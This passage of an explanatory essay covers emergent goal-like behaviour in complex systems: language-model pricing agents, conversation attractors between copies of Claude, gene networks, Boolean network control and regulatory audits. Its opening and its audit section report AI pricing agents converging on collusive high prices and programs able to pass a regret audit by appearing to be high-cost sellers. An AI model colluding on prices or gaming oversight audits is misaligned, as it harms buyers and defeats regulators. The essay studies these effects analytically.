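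Recent work has moved from Q-learners to language models that set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on whether such models reach high prices without instructions to collude, and what mechanism is responsible if they do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that existing studies mostly pair identical or nearly identical agents, and argues that collusion weakens when one agent is less patient than the other, since the impatient one has more to gain from undercutting now. This would make sense if the agents weigh present gains against future losses, but a pricing pattern that depended on the agents being alike would also be fragile.

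Forcing a price rise and changing the partner would help distinguish these explanations, and both tests work on language models. Checking every situation, as was possible with 225 of them, does not work because a language model can respond to the whole history of a conversation, and nobody can list every possible history and follow each one to its end.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

Unlike the pricing programs, which try to maximise profit, two copies of a language model in an open-ended conversation have no score to maximise while they talk, yet their conversations often end in the same way.

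Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on how the company tested its new models, describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. The experimenters gave them a prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to effusive thanks and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or silence in the form of blank space. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

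Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training. When the experimenters later showed Claude the transcripts, it described such exchanges as positive and joyful. This is only weak evidence that the models had been steering towards them, since a model can describe almost any friendly conversation as joyful.

*The Claude Bliss Attractor* develops a simpler explanation, in which a slight bias compounds as a model builds on its own output. If each message were 10% more spiritual than the last, the conversation would be about 17 times as spiritual after 30 turns. In ordinary use, a person interrupts this process by bringing up new things, but a second copy of the model has the same bias and strengthens it. This explains the drift without assuming that the model has a goal, though it does not explain why the bias is towards spirituality.

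Newer models drift towards other subjects and endings. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a repeat of the experiment, with 200 conversations for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% with Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of conversations with Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Copies of Opus 4.6 most often ended up exchanging single emoji. In 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations, the copies finished by discussing, coherently but in circles, why they could not end the conversation.

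*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026) seems to contradict this. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does reach the spiritual state, as do Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, and that all four get there in the first half of the conversation and stay. The study used a language model to assign each conversation to one of six phases, and counted both "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression" as bliss. This study might count a conversation that shrinks to a few emoji as symbolic compression, while Anthropic's scheme might count it as a plain exchange of emoji. That could explain at least part of the disagreement. The name of an attractor, like the "goal" of clustering in the sorting lists, depends on what someone decided to measure.

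In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared where debates between models ended, without naming the themes in advance. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for each topic. For every model, the final replies from debates with its own copy were closer to one another than to those of any other model. The final replies fell in the same regions when the experimenters removed the assigned sides, and when they repeated selected debates.

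### Does the drift survive interruption?

A language model's next reply depends on the text it is given and on chance, so interrupting a conversation amounts to starting from a different text. An experimenter learns more by making a lasting change, as with the program that finds the square root of two.

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports an experiment in which two copies of GPT-5.2 talked to each other. Copies of this model tend to design frameworks and procedures when they talk, so the experimenter added a standing instruction that forbade frameworks, protocols, decision trees and much else. The conversation began with ordinary remarks about being busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22, one copy was prompting the other to pick two words from a menu so that it could prescribe a ten-minute exercise, and by the last turn they had a set of rules for writing a paragraph.

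This is the best evidence that such drift can get past an obstacle. But it comes from one conversation, and the instruction may simply have lost influence as the conversation filled up with the model's own text. When the experimenter kept the ban and also told the copies to talk about climbing, they stayed on climbing in all three runs and did not switch to building a framework, though they kept the model's habit of talking like engineers diagnosing a fault. Having something to do also usually diverted Claude Opus 4. In automated tests where it had a task or a role to play, it reached the blissful state within 50 turns only about 13% of the time.

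A model's partner also affects where it ends up. Ko and Geiping found that when two different models debated, each tended to end up closer to the other's usual region than when it debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku drew other models towards its style, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily towards its partner's. The pricing programs' prices also depended on the pair, although the models at least keep some of their habits with a new partner.

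Training can also create or remove the drift. The same post on attractor states examined OLMo, whose developers publish versions from different stages of its training. At one stage, every conversation got stuck repeating two messages word for word. Later stages produced fantasy stories and programming tutorials, and near the end of another training phase, four of five conversations turned into meditative fragments. The released models had no single characteristic theme. If these conversations had a goal, it changed several times during training without anyone choosing it.

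In the standard experiment, the copies have to keep replying for 30 turns, even after they have said goodbye, so some of the repetition at the end may occur because they have nothing left to say and cannot stop. In the simplest and most telling disturbance, Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end the conversation whenever they liked. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but they left after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual exchanges began. Telling the models that they could leave may have changed the conversation in other ways, but if they had been trying to reach the blissful state, they could have stayed until they did.

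## How can an unknown goal be looked for?

Anyone who read the transcripts could see that copies of Claude were drifting towards cosmic unity. The clustering in the sorting lists was much easier to miss, because it appears only if someone records which rule each element follows and compares neighbours. This is a problem for every test of pursuit, since an experimenter has to guess what a system's goal might be before trying to push the system away from it or block its way there.

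Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clustering was the only emergent behaviour they examined, and that other things "could be happening that we do not yet know to test for". They call for broad, unbiased analyses to help people find goals they would otherwise overlook.

The sorting rules suggest a second candidate. Under the selection rule, every element first targets the leftmost position. When selection and bubble elements are mixed, the first jumps therefore carry selection elements to the left and push any bubble elements they displace to the right. The average position of the selection elements should shift left early in the run, then return towards the middle as the numbers fall into order. Nobody wrote this shift into the rules either, and an experimenter who measured only clustering would miss it.

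### Letting a program set its own targets

Random experiments are the obvious way to find out what a system can do, but they waste effort if most of them end in the same way. Curiosity-driven exploration, which roboticists developed to model how a curious learner explores, avoids some of this waste. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025) divides it into four steps:

1. Pick a target outcome, taking earlier results into account.
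2. Use those results to choose settings that might produce it.
3. Run the system with those settings.
4. Record the settings and the actual outcome, whether or not it matches the target.

*AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2025) used a simple version. It described each outcome by two measurements, which can be plotted as a point on a chart. After some random experiments, the program draws a rectangle around all the points reached, enlarges it by 30% and picks a random target inside it. It then finds the earlier experiment that came closest to the target, changes its starting values slightly and runs the system again. Many targets lie outside the range of earlier outcomes, so the program keeps testing the edges of that range. A run that misses its target is still useful because it may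 produce a new outcome.

The search program uses the targets only to choose the next experiment, not as guesses about what the system itself pursues.

### What gene networks can reach

Etcheverry's team, which included Levin, applied this search to 30 published models of gene regulation and other cell chemistry. Each model is a set of equations for how the levels of several substances change. The team defined an outcome as the final levels of two of these substances and counted each suitable pair in each model as a separate system, which gave 432 systems. The program could change only the starting levels.

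After 290 experiments per system, curiosity search had on average found a wider range of outcomes than random search found in 900. In one model, of a signalling pathway involving the proteins RKIP and ERK, a large share of the possible starting conditions lead to an ERK level near zero, so random search kept landing there and missed whole regions that curiosity search found.

But for someone looking for goals, the outcome that took up so much of the random search is the interesting one, because many different starts led to it. This is what Nagel meant by plasticity. Curiosity search targets rare outcomes, so its results show what a system can do but not what it usually does. An experimenter who wants to find a tendency also needs random starts.

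Etcheverry and colleagues call any steady state that a system reaches a "goal", and say that the word does not imply a purpose. A model with many such states doesn't necessarily pursue any of them. If a set of reactions neither makes nor destroys a certain protein, for example, the total amount of that protein never changes, so starting with more of it can lead to a different final state. The team also favoured variety by leaving out pairs of substances that had too few end states. They generated 300 random networks for comparison, but none passed the same filter, so they used the most varied of them. The biological networks reached a much wider range of states. Some of that difference must come from the filter, and some may come from the simple equations behind the random networks, as the team acknowledges.

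To find out which end states were robust, they repeated a sample of runs with three kinds of disturbance: random noise, sudden pushes, and "walls" that obstructed the system's usual path. They scored sensitivity as the distance between the old and new end points, divided by the extent of the original path. The typical score was low. One system followed a path full of loops and detours and returned to it after many different pushes. Another returned to its path after meeting walls, while a third usually stopped or went off course.

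However, the low scores for pushes do not by themselves show that a system corrected its path. A single push was only 5–15% of the extent of the path, so a system that corrected nothing and ended up displaced by the whole push would score about 0.05 to 0.15. The walls are better evidence because they change the surroundings, whereas a push amounts to a new start, as it did for the square-root program.

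The choice of measurements also limits what such a search can find. In the main study, the team excluded pairs of substances whose levels kept oscillating. In a separate task, to find circuits that oscillate, they described each outcome by its frequencies. Curiosity search found 1,167 oscillating circuits in 5,000 trials, compared with 42 for random search. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) uses self-set targets to control self-organising patterns as well as discover them, but people still have to decide how to describe a pattern.

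### Searching by appearance

An image model can supply the description instead. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a caption that fits it. Their method, called ASAL, draws the state of a simulation as an image and can search for three things:

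- a simulation that comes to look like a caption, such as "a caterpillar"
- a simulation that keeps producing images unlike its earlier ones
- a set of simulations that all look different from one another

For the second search, ASAL compares each image with the most similar earlier image from the same run. A lower average similarity means more lasting novelty. Kumar's team scored every rule in a family that includes the Game of Life. Each rule determines whether a cell will be live at the next step, based on whether it is live now and how many of its neighbours are live, from zero to eight. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices, and so 262,144 possible rules. The Game of Life scored in the top 5%, along with about 13,000 others.

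This kind of search could draw attention to behaviour nobody had thought to measure, but it can't show that a system pursues a goal. A pattern that breaks up at the first disturbance may look just as good as one that repairs itself. The team also searched for a rule that produces an image of "one cell" and later "two cells", and they write that the resulting rule inherently enables self-replication. But the search rewarded only those two appearances. A test of whether the rule copies cells would be to start it with two and see whether it makes four.

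What CLIP can detect also depends on how people draw the simulation. In an image of a list being sorted, clustering would be invisible unless someone had coloured the elements by type. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model that proposes new captions to search for, so people don't have to invent them, but the search still depends on what the images look like.

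A better use of CLIP for this purpose would be to damage a pattern and measure whether its image becomes similar to the original again. Kumar and colleagues came closest to this when they ran one of the rules they had discovered from a different starting state and got a similar sequence of images.

### Changing what an action does

If one of these searches turns up a promising property, *Discovering Agents* offers a way to test it, based on the same idea as its example of a rock in a pipe, discussed earlier. The experimenter changes the effect of a system's actions and checks whether the policy changes too.

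Its main example is a mouse on ice. Cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise. The mouse moves the way it chooses 75% of the time, and slips the opposite way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way 75% of the time. The two chances change places, so a mouse that wants cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, should start choosing left.

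The test can also separate ends from means, which MacDermott and colleagues' score cannot do. The experimenter gives the mouse cheese at random, regardless of where it goes. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese, but if it keeps adjusting, it cares about the position itself.

A thermostat gives a less obvious result. The paper considers a heater that someone has altered to cool the room. The table adds two other changes and compares the thermostat with an agent that wants the room at 20 degrees and has learned about each change.

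| Change | Thermostat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The heater has half its usual power | keeps the heater on for longer | keeps the heater on for longer |
| The heater cools the room | switches it on when the room is cold | leaves it off when the room is cold |
| The heater no longer affects the room | still calls for more heat on colder days | has no reason to vary its calls |

The first change makes the thermostat look adaptive, but its rule, "switch on below 20 degrees", stays the same. After the second change, that rule makes a cold room colder, so the thermostat fails this test, although it passes most of the earlier tests for pursuit. According to *Discovering Agents*, the thermostat and its designers together would pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room.

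Testing the thermostat together with its designers doesn't help much in a search for unintended goals, because the designers adapt it to achieve what they intended. Testing a policy together with the training process that created it is more useful. Krueger and colleagues in effect did this when they moved their learners between environments. Cooperation largely disappeared, which suggests that training had produced it because it led to later reward. A policy that no longer learns will usually fail the test if tested alone, as the thermostat does.

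The causal test also requires the experimenter to propose candidate goals. If the experimenter leaves the real goal out of the model, the test will label one of that goal's causes as the goal. For example, if the model omitted the cheese, the mouse would seem to care about its position for its own sake.

### Does selection leave a mark?

Looking for a system's goal would take much less work if its behaviour first showed that it had one. Stephen Wolfram proposes something like this in the Wolfram Institute's *What's Special about Life?* (2025), arguing that rules selected for a simple purpose tend to produce behaviour with visible mechanisms, whatever the purpose is.

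Wolfram's experiments used rows of cells in four colours. In one, the goal was to turn a single coloured cell into three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. The program changed the rule at random, one entry at a time, and kept any change that didn't make the result worse. One search took about 4,000 steps to find a perfect solution. The patterns along the way became complicated and then simpler again, and successful rules usually had repeated motifs and parts that worked somewhat independently. He calls this "mechanoidal behavior".

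He measured it by compressing the patterns. Random rules mostly gave patterns that compressed to almost nothing or hardly at all, and selected rules tended to give patterns in between.

Other results in the same essay count against using this as a detector. When Wolfram selected rules whose patterns die after exactly 50 steps, most of them worked for no obvious reason. He selected other rules to produce all four colours equally often, and changing one cell typically spoiled the result. When he also required the rules to withstand such changes, the exact solutions were often simple. In that experiment, the visible mechanism seems to come more from selecting for robustness than from selecting for a purpose.

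Wolfram also reports no error rate. To use compressed size as a warning sign, someone would need to know how many unselected rules fall in the same range. He notes that random rules often produce patches of regularity too, and describes the work as "just a beginning".

People wrote the sorting rules to sort, so any visible mechanism in the sorting lists could come from that purpose. Even a reliable mark of purpose would therefore suggest only that the rules have some purpose, not that they have a second, unintended one.

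### Five false findings in a hundred

Testing many properties makes false positives likely, a problem Zhang and colleagues largely avoided by examining only one. Scientists often count a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. If an experimenter tests 100 properties and none is present, an average of five will still appear significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

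A candidate goal found in one set of runs needs to be tested in new runs. If five false candidates are tested again at the same 5% level, an average of 0.25 will pass. The experimenter can make the second round stricter by dividing 5% by the number of candidates and using the result as the level for each test, which keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less.

The number of tests is easy to underestimate. Someone who measures the highest, average and final levels of clustering in a run, then reports only the best result, has done three tests. The thousands of swaps within a run are also not independent pieces of evidence, because each swap starts from the arrangement the last one left.

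New runs protect against chance but not against a wrong explanation. If clustering comes only from a difference in speed, it will appear in every new set of runs. The comparison must therefore include a *null model* that reproduces the known mechanisms and lacks only the suspected goal. For the sorting lists, running the same rule under two labels is not enough, because this removes the difference in speed along with every other difference.

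Even a good null model will differ slightly from the real system, and with enough runs almost any difference becomes statistically significant. The experimenter should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If the difference is that large, the experimenter still has to test whether the system keeps moving toward the candidate goal when disturbed.

### A search of a mixed sorting list

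This procedure applies the methods to lists of 100 different numbers, half of them following the bubble rule and half the selection rule.

1. Write down the rules, including how the program shares out turns, and log every turn so that anyone can replay a run.

2. Work out what the rules already imply. They bring small numbers to the left, and the first jumps of the selection elements carry those elements left too, so neither result needs a goal to explain it.

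3. List the properties to measure before looking at any runs. They might include clustering, the average position of each type, the distance each element travels and how often the same two elements meet. Count every version of a measurement as a separate property.

4. Explore. Use random lists to find out which outcomes are common, and curiosity search to find out which are possible. Then start lists with very different values of each property and look for values that come together as sorting proceeds. Keep a handful of candidates.

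5. Turn each candidate into an exact prediction. One might be that when half the inversions are gone, clustering will be between 0.66 and 0.72, whether it started at 0.3 or at 0.8.

6. Build the null models. One is the two-speed bubble list proposed earlier. In another, half the elements make jumps as long as those of selection elements, but choose at random among the swaps that would put two numbers in the right order. Include plain random shuffling as well, because it would also bring clustering of 0.3 and 0.8 together, at about 0.5.

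7. Test the predictions on new lists, with the stricter threshold. Count each list once, however many swaps it makes.

8. Disturb the lists. At a fixed stage of sorting, reassign the types, as suggested earlier, so that clustering goes up in some lists and down in others. In other lists, freeze a few elements. Do the same to the null models, and count a recovery as evidence only if it is clearly stronger than theirs.

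9. Separate candidates that usually occur together. If clustering rises whenever the selection elements move left, create some lists with high clustering and no shift to the left, and others with the reverse, then see which property recovers.

10. Ask whether the elements would change their rules if their swaps had different effects. Here nobody needs to run the experiment, because the rules are fixed. A property that has passed every other step could therefore be a goal only in the sense in which a thermostat has one.

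11. Publish the whole list of properties, including those that failed. If none survived, the result applies only to those properties and those disturbances, and the next experimenter can start with something that isn't on the list.

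## How can such behaviour be steered or prevented?

If the clustering in the sorting lists is only a by-product of speed, giving both types the same number of moves should stop it. Krueger and colleagues similarly removed a cause by swapping their learners between environments. Often, though, nobody knows the cause, or the system can't work normally without it. Designers can then intervene in several other places, each of which requires different knowledge.

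### Changing what pays

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the potential rose from 0 to 2 to 3 as the players switched to defection. Suppose someone charges each player 3 for defecting. The first switch now changes that player's payoff by 2 − 3 = −1, and the second by 1 − 3 = −2, so the potential goes from 0 to −1 to −3. The players still follow the rule "improve your own payoff", but it now leads to cooperation. If both start by defecting, the first to switch to cooperation gains 2, and the other then gains 1 by doing the same.

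The size of the charge matters more than it might seem:

| Charge for defecting | Potential with 0, 1 and 2 defectors | Where the players end up |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 2, 3 | both defect |
| 1.5 | 0, 0.5, 0 | one defects, the other cooperates |
| 3 | 0, −1, −3 | both cooperate |

With a charge of 1.5, the lone defector gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Neither can do better by switching, so they stay there. Half the charge therefore replaces mutual defection, where each player got 1, with one player exploiting the other.

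A designer can end up in the middle row by accident. If inspectors catch only half of all defections, a charge of 3 amounts to 1.5 on average. If a lone defector actually gains 4 instead of 2, a charge of 3 still leaves the first defector a gain of 1, although the second would lose 2. And if the players have a third option that works like defection under another name, the charge does not apply to it. So the designer has to know the players' options, their payoffs and how reliably their actions can be observed. If the players are learning programs, the designer also has to know how they learn, since Krueger's learners cooperated even though their rewards seemed to rule it out.

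In general, the right charge for a player's move is the amount by which it reduces everyone else's total payoff. The player's gain after the charge then equals the change in the total payoff for all players, so that total becomes the potential. In the dilemma, the first player to defect lowers the other's payoff by 3, and the second lowers the first's by 4. In Grauwin's city, the same rule would mean that residents' moves tend to raise total satisfaction, but an official would have to know how crowding affects every resident to set the charges.

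Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes changing the surroundings instead, by limiting learning agents' resources so that they could not keep up habits they might otherwise get stuck in. Belikov describes a planned experiment, without results, and does not specify which habits would replace the old ones. Neither approach is much use for the sorting elements, which have no payoffs and do not learn.

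### Holding selected parts

Some systems are networks of parts that someone can force into a chosen state, for example by blocking a protein with a drug. The difficulty is choosing which parts to hold. Take four lamps with these rules:

- A is on if B is off.
- B is on if A is off.
- C is on if A or D is on.
- D is on if C is on.

The lamps update one at a time in random order. They always settle with one of three sets of lamps lit: A, C and D; B, C and D; or B alone.

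Suppose lamps A, C and D are lit and C is the one we don't want. If we hold C off, D goes off too, but when we let go, A turns C back on. If we hold A off instead, B comes on, but C and D keep each other lit. If we hold both A and C off, B comes on and D goes off, and the lamps stay that way after we let go.

*Cell fate reprogramming by control of intracellular network dynamics* (Zañudo and Albert, 2014) presents a systematic way to make this choice in Boolean networks, whose parts are either on or off. The method is to find stable motifs, which are minimal groups of parts, linked by feedback, whose states keep one another fixed whatever the rest of the network does. The lamps have three: A on with B off, A off with B on, and C and D both on. "C and D both off" is not a stable motif at first, because A could light C, but it becomes one once A is off for good. Fixing these motifs in the right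 order leads to a chosen attractor. To leave only B lit, we fix A off and then C off. To light A, C and D, we only need to hold A on, because the states of the other lamps follow from that.

This requires knowing every part's rule. Bernold Fiedler, Atsushi Mochizuki and colleagues developed a method that needs only the wiring, meaning which parts affect which. It selects a feedback vertex set, which is a set of parts that includes at least one from every feedback loop, and holds each of those parts in the state it has in the desired attractor. The remaining parts form no loops, so the system has only one attractor and must end up there. *Structure-based approach can identify driver nodes in ensembles of biologically-inspired Boolean networks* (2023) explains that this reasoning applies to Boolean networks as well as to the continuous systems for which Fiedler and Mochizuki proved it. The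 lamps have two loops, A with B and C with D, so this method always holds two lamps, even when holding one would be enough.

The number of parts to hold varies widely between networks. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) gives the example of a gene network that drives the daily rhythms of mice, where it is 7 of 21. In *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016) calculated the number for many real networks, including in their count any parts that receive no input from the others. Most kinds of biological network required holding between 1% and 18% of their parts, social networks more than 21%, and some networks within organisations over half. Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, but fast methods find sets close to the smallest.

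Knowing a network's rules can reduce the number of parts that must be held fixed to steer it. In a five-part network studied by Zañudo and Albert, holding two parts was enough to steer it to any of its four attractors, whereas using a feedback vertex set required holding four. They also tried their method on a published 60-part model of a blood cancer in which diseased immune cells fail to die when they should. Without intervention, 62% of starting states led to cell death. Holding one part, the signalling molecule S1P, switched off raised this to 100%, and the cells in the model remained on course to die after the intervention ended. Laboratory studies had already found that blocking S1P signalling kills such cells.

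Steering towards a chosen attractor worked every time, as their proof shows it must. Blocking an unwanted attractor was much less reliable. In the five-part network, they found three parts whose states seemed to lead to the unwanted attractor. Reversing either of two of these parts worked. Holding the third part off removed three of the four original attractors, including the unwanted one, but created two new ones. When they stopped holding it off, the network was more likely to end up in the unwanted attractor than if they had done nothing. In the cancer model, holding a protein called TBET off was a candidate for blocking either the disease or cell death, since both outcomes can depend on it. It cut cell death from 62% of starting states to 10%, so using it to block the disease would have made things worse.

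Holding parts can also interfere with a system's ordinary work, as the immovable elements did in the bubble lists.

### Letting a program learn to steer

*The Artificial Experimentalist* describes a program called CARL that learns by practice how to steer Lenia patterns, for example by turning one left. Nobody has worked out the mechanism for doing this. At each step, CARL receives the last four states of the grid and can add or subtract a fixed amount in the cells around one spot, or do nothing. Lenia's rule then runs for a step.

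The researchers first wanted CARL to create patterns that hold together by themselves. They did not reward it for this directly. They gave it a target for the total of all the cell values and scored every step as

−√(|total − target| / number of cells) − cost of acting

where the cost applies only if CARL changes something. The grid has 4,096 cells, so with a cost of 0.1, one intervention is as expensive as missing the target by 41 for one step. CARL can keep correcting the total, or it can build a pattern that keeps the total steady and then leave it alone. The second option is cheaper, so a payoff for one thing was supposed to produce another.

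The researchers trained CARL on 85 Lenia rules for two million steps. They then ran each final grid for 5,000 steps without intervention and checked that something remained and that it filled no more than a tenth of the grid's capacity. CARL made lasting patterns more often, and under more of the rules, than several simple strategies, one of which added or removed material at random places to bring the total closer to the target. CARL did best with targets between 100 and 150. With very low targets it made almost no lasting patterns, probably because patterns that small cannot sustain themselves. With high targets it sometimes made several separate patterns whose totals added up to the target.

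The researchers attribute this success to the cost of acting, but their evidence is weak. When they tested the trained program with no cost, it made lasting patterns nearly as often. They suspect that varying the cost during training was crucial, but testing this would require training a second program without varying the cost.

A second version of CARL learned to steer. The researchers gave it 24 moving patterns and target directions from two opposite quarters of the compass, and scored how well each pattern's movement matched the target, from 1 for exactly right to −1 for exactly backwards. They then tried directions and patterns that it had not practised with:

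| | Practised directions | New directions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised patterns | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| New patterns | 0.91 | 0.76 |

A constant error of about 25 degrees would give 0.91, and one of about 40 degrees would give 0.76. These averages include the time the patterns took to turn, so the final headings may have been more accurate. The program had learned something that applied to new patterns, but had only partly learned to turn them in new directions.

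People then used the program to guide patterns through mazes by choosing a direction at each moment. The program could not detect the walls, and some patterns broke up or exploded when they hit one. When acting was heavily penalised, the program sometimes intervened too rarely to keep a disturbed pattern in shape, and it generally could not repair a pattern that had begun to fall apart.

CARL often had to push a pattern only briefly, and the pattern then kept its new course. This fits the earlier finding that Lenia patterns may restore their form but not their heading. Steering is easiest when it changes something the system does not restore, so CARL's success with direction is little evidence of how hard it would be to make a pattern maintain a different shape.

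People can use the method without working out what a rule increases. But it needs a full view of the system, a simulation that can run millions of steps, and a score for the desired result. People also had to choose the score and the possible actions. The researchers acknowledge that living tissue, which they hope to control eventually, does not offer these conveniences.

### Training instead of rewiring

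Levin places systems on a continuum according to the tools that work on them. It starts with systems that people can change only by rewiring them, followed by systems with an adjustable set point, like thermostats, then systems that respond to rewards and punishments, and finally systems that respond to reasons. He insists that only experiments can show where a given system belongs. If a system is trainable, it may be much easier to control through its experience than through its parts. People trained animals this way for thousands of years without knowing any neuroscience.

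Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, tested this idea on 35 published models of gene regulation and other cell chemistry. They left the equations alone and only changed the level of one or two substances temporarily, usually to 100 times normal. If another substance's level stayed different afterwards, they called this a memory. They also looked for conditioning like that of Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a signal that had accompanied food. They paired a substance that affected the response with one that did not, then checked whether the second had begun to affect it too.

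They found some kind of memory in all but four models, three of which had fewer than four substances. Most memories did not fade, and many survived random noise. Random networks did not show similar behaviour. The team also found patterns of stimulation that removed unwanted changes, such as the weakening of a response with repetition that happens when a drug stops working. If this carried over to real cells, doctors could sometimes change a cell's response without editing its genes.

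But training a system successfully does not show that it had a goal beforehand. The four lamps meet the same definition of memory. If we start with only B lit and hold A on for a moment, C and D come on, and they stay on even if we then hold A off. The lamps' future behaviour depends on what happened to them, but nothing suggests that they were pursuing anything before or after. Biswas and colleagues grant that feedback loops may explain the simpler memories, and compare them to a latch, an electronic circuit that works in the same way. They argue that a latch is still a memory. That is fair, but it does not support Levin's further claim that there are "competencies and agendas" down to the level of molecules.

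Conditioning may require little more than bistability, the property of having two stable states. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* uses it to model associative learning in gene networks. This kind of learning may also be much narrower than an animal's. In *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks*, simulated networks evolved to associate two stimuli, but only a particular pair that their chemistry already specified. Each new association would probably need a new pathway. A trainer therefore has to find out which associations a network can learn, and Biswas and colleagues did this by trying every combination of roles for the network's substances.

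Levin's work on flatworms comes closer to changing a goal. A piece cut from a flatworm normally grows into a complete worm with one head. His team altered the electrical state of the tissue without changing its genes, and the pieces grew into worms with two heads. When the team cut these worms, the pieces again grew into two-headed worms. This is better evidence of a changed goal than a lasting response in a gene network, because the altered worms repair damage towards the new form, as the earlier test of moving the target requires.

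### Auditing from outside

A regulator who suspects that pricing programs are keeping prices high may be unable to change or understand their code. American courts generally require evidence of an explicit agreement to find sellers guilty of collusion, and programs that learned separately have made no such agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose judging each seller by its results. Their test measures regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned if, every time it charged a certain price, it had charged some other price instead. The test calculates this gain for each price the seller used and adds up the gains, weighted by how often the seller charged each price.

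In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and a buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Competition leads to prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose they charge 0.60 and 0.65 instead. The first seller's prospects, if the other stays at 0.65, follow from the example:

| First seller's price | Chance of a sale | Average profit at its true cost of 0.10 | Average profit if its cost were 0.30 |
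|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 44% | 0.176 | 0.088 |
| 0.55 | 39% | 0.175 | 0.097 |
| 0.60 | 34% | 0.169 | 0.102 |
| 0.65 | 29% | 0.159 | 0.101 |

At its true cost, the seller could earn about 0.006 more per customer by charging 0.50, and this forgone profit is its regret. A seller with no regret is already responding to its rival as profitably as it can, and if no seller has any regret, the prices are competitive in the economists' sense. The test therefore works whether high prices come from punishment or from programs that never learned to undercut. It was hard to tell which of these explained the high prices set by Calvano's programs.

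A simpler test would compare a seller's earnings with what the best single price would have earned, but it is too lenient. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.50, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. The seller would pass the simpler test because it earns more than it would with any single price. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and the stricter test detects this.

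The test's main weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that its result depends on the seller's cost, and the regulator usually knows only a range of possible costs. The test uses whichever cost in that range gives the seller the least regret. If the seller's cost were 0.30, then 0.60 would be its best price and it would have no regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, showed that a seller can pass for this reason without any cheating. They gave Q-learners their true costs and let them compete for a million rounds. The programs mostly settled on 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail if the regulator knew its true cost and pass if the regulator had to allow for a cost of 0.30. They recommend investigating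 what costs are reasonable in the market.

The test as originally proposed also passes sellers who ignore information that would have led them to lower prices. It may also fail a seller who isn't colluding with anyone but whose program sets prices poorly.

The audit also depends on what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge. In the first version, a seller had to try every price at random now and then and record the probabilities. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For a price the seller never tries, it assumes that sales would have been as high as at the nearest lower price the seller did try, or that every customer would have bought if there is no such price. A lack of information therefore counts against the seller.

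Either way, the guarantee requires a vast amount of data. With 19 prices, a threshold of 0.006 and 95% confidence, for example, the published formula gives about 280 billion rounds, even if the seller tries all the prices equally often. Less data may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case, but Hartline and colleagues suggest using the audit mainly in online markets with very frequent sales.

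### Choosing a method

| Method | What someone must know first | Main cost | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing payoffs | everyone's options and payoffs | observing behaviour and collecting charges | too small a charge can favour a lone defector |
| Holding parts, using stable motifs | every part's rule | analysing the network | blocking one attractor can create others |
| Holding parts, using a feedback vertex set | the wiring, and the target states of the held parts | holding more parts | the held parts may stop doing their ordinary work |
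| Learned steering | the system's full state, and a score for the result | millions of practice steps | disturbed patterns can break up |
| Training | which stimuli affect which responses | trying many combinations | an unwanted change may be permanent |
| Auditing | prices, sales and a range of costs | very large records | programs that look like high-cost sellers pass |

When someone knows the rules of a small network, stable motifs are the best choice, because a proof guarantees the result and the intervention can be brief. Learned steering is more suitable for a large system that is easy to simulate but hard to analyse. Training suits a system when people can change its inputs but not its parts, provided that a mistake would do little harm. An audit is the only one of these methods that works without access to the system, but it can only detect a problem, which someone else must then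 correct. Audits could also gradually lead sellers to favour programs that behave as if costs were high, if sellers choose whichever approved program earns the most.

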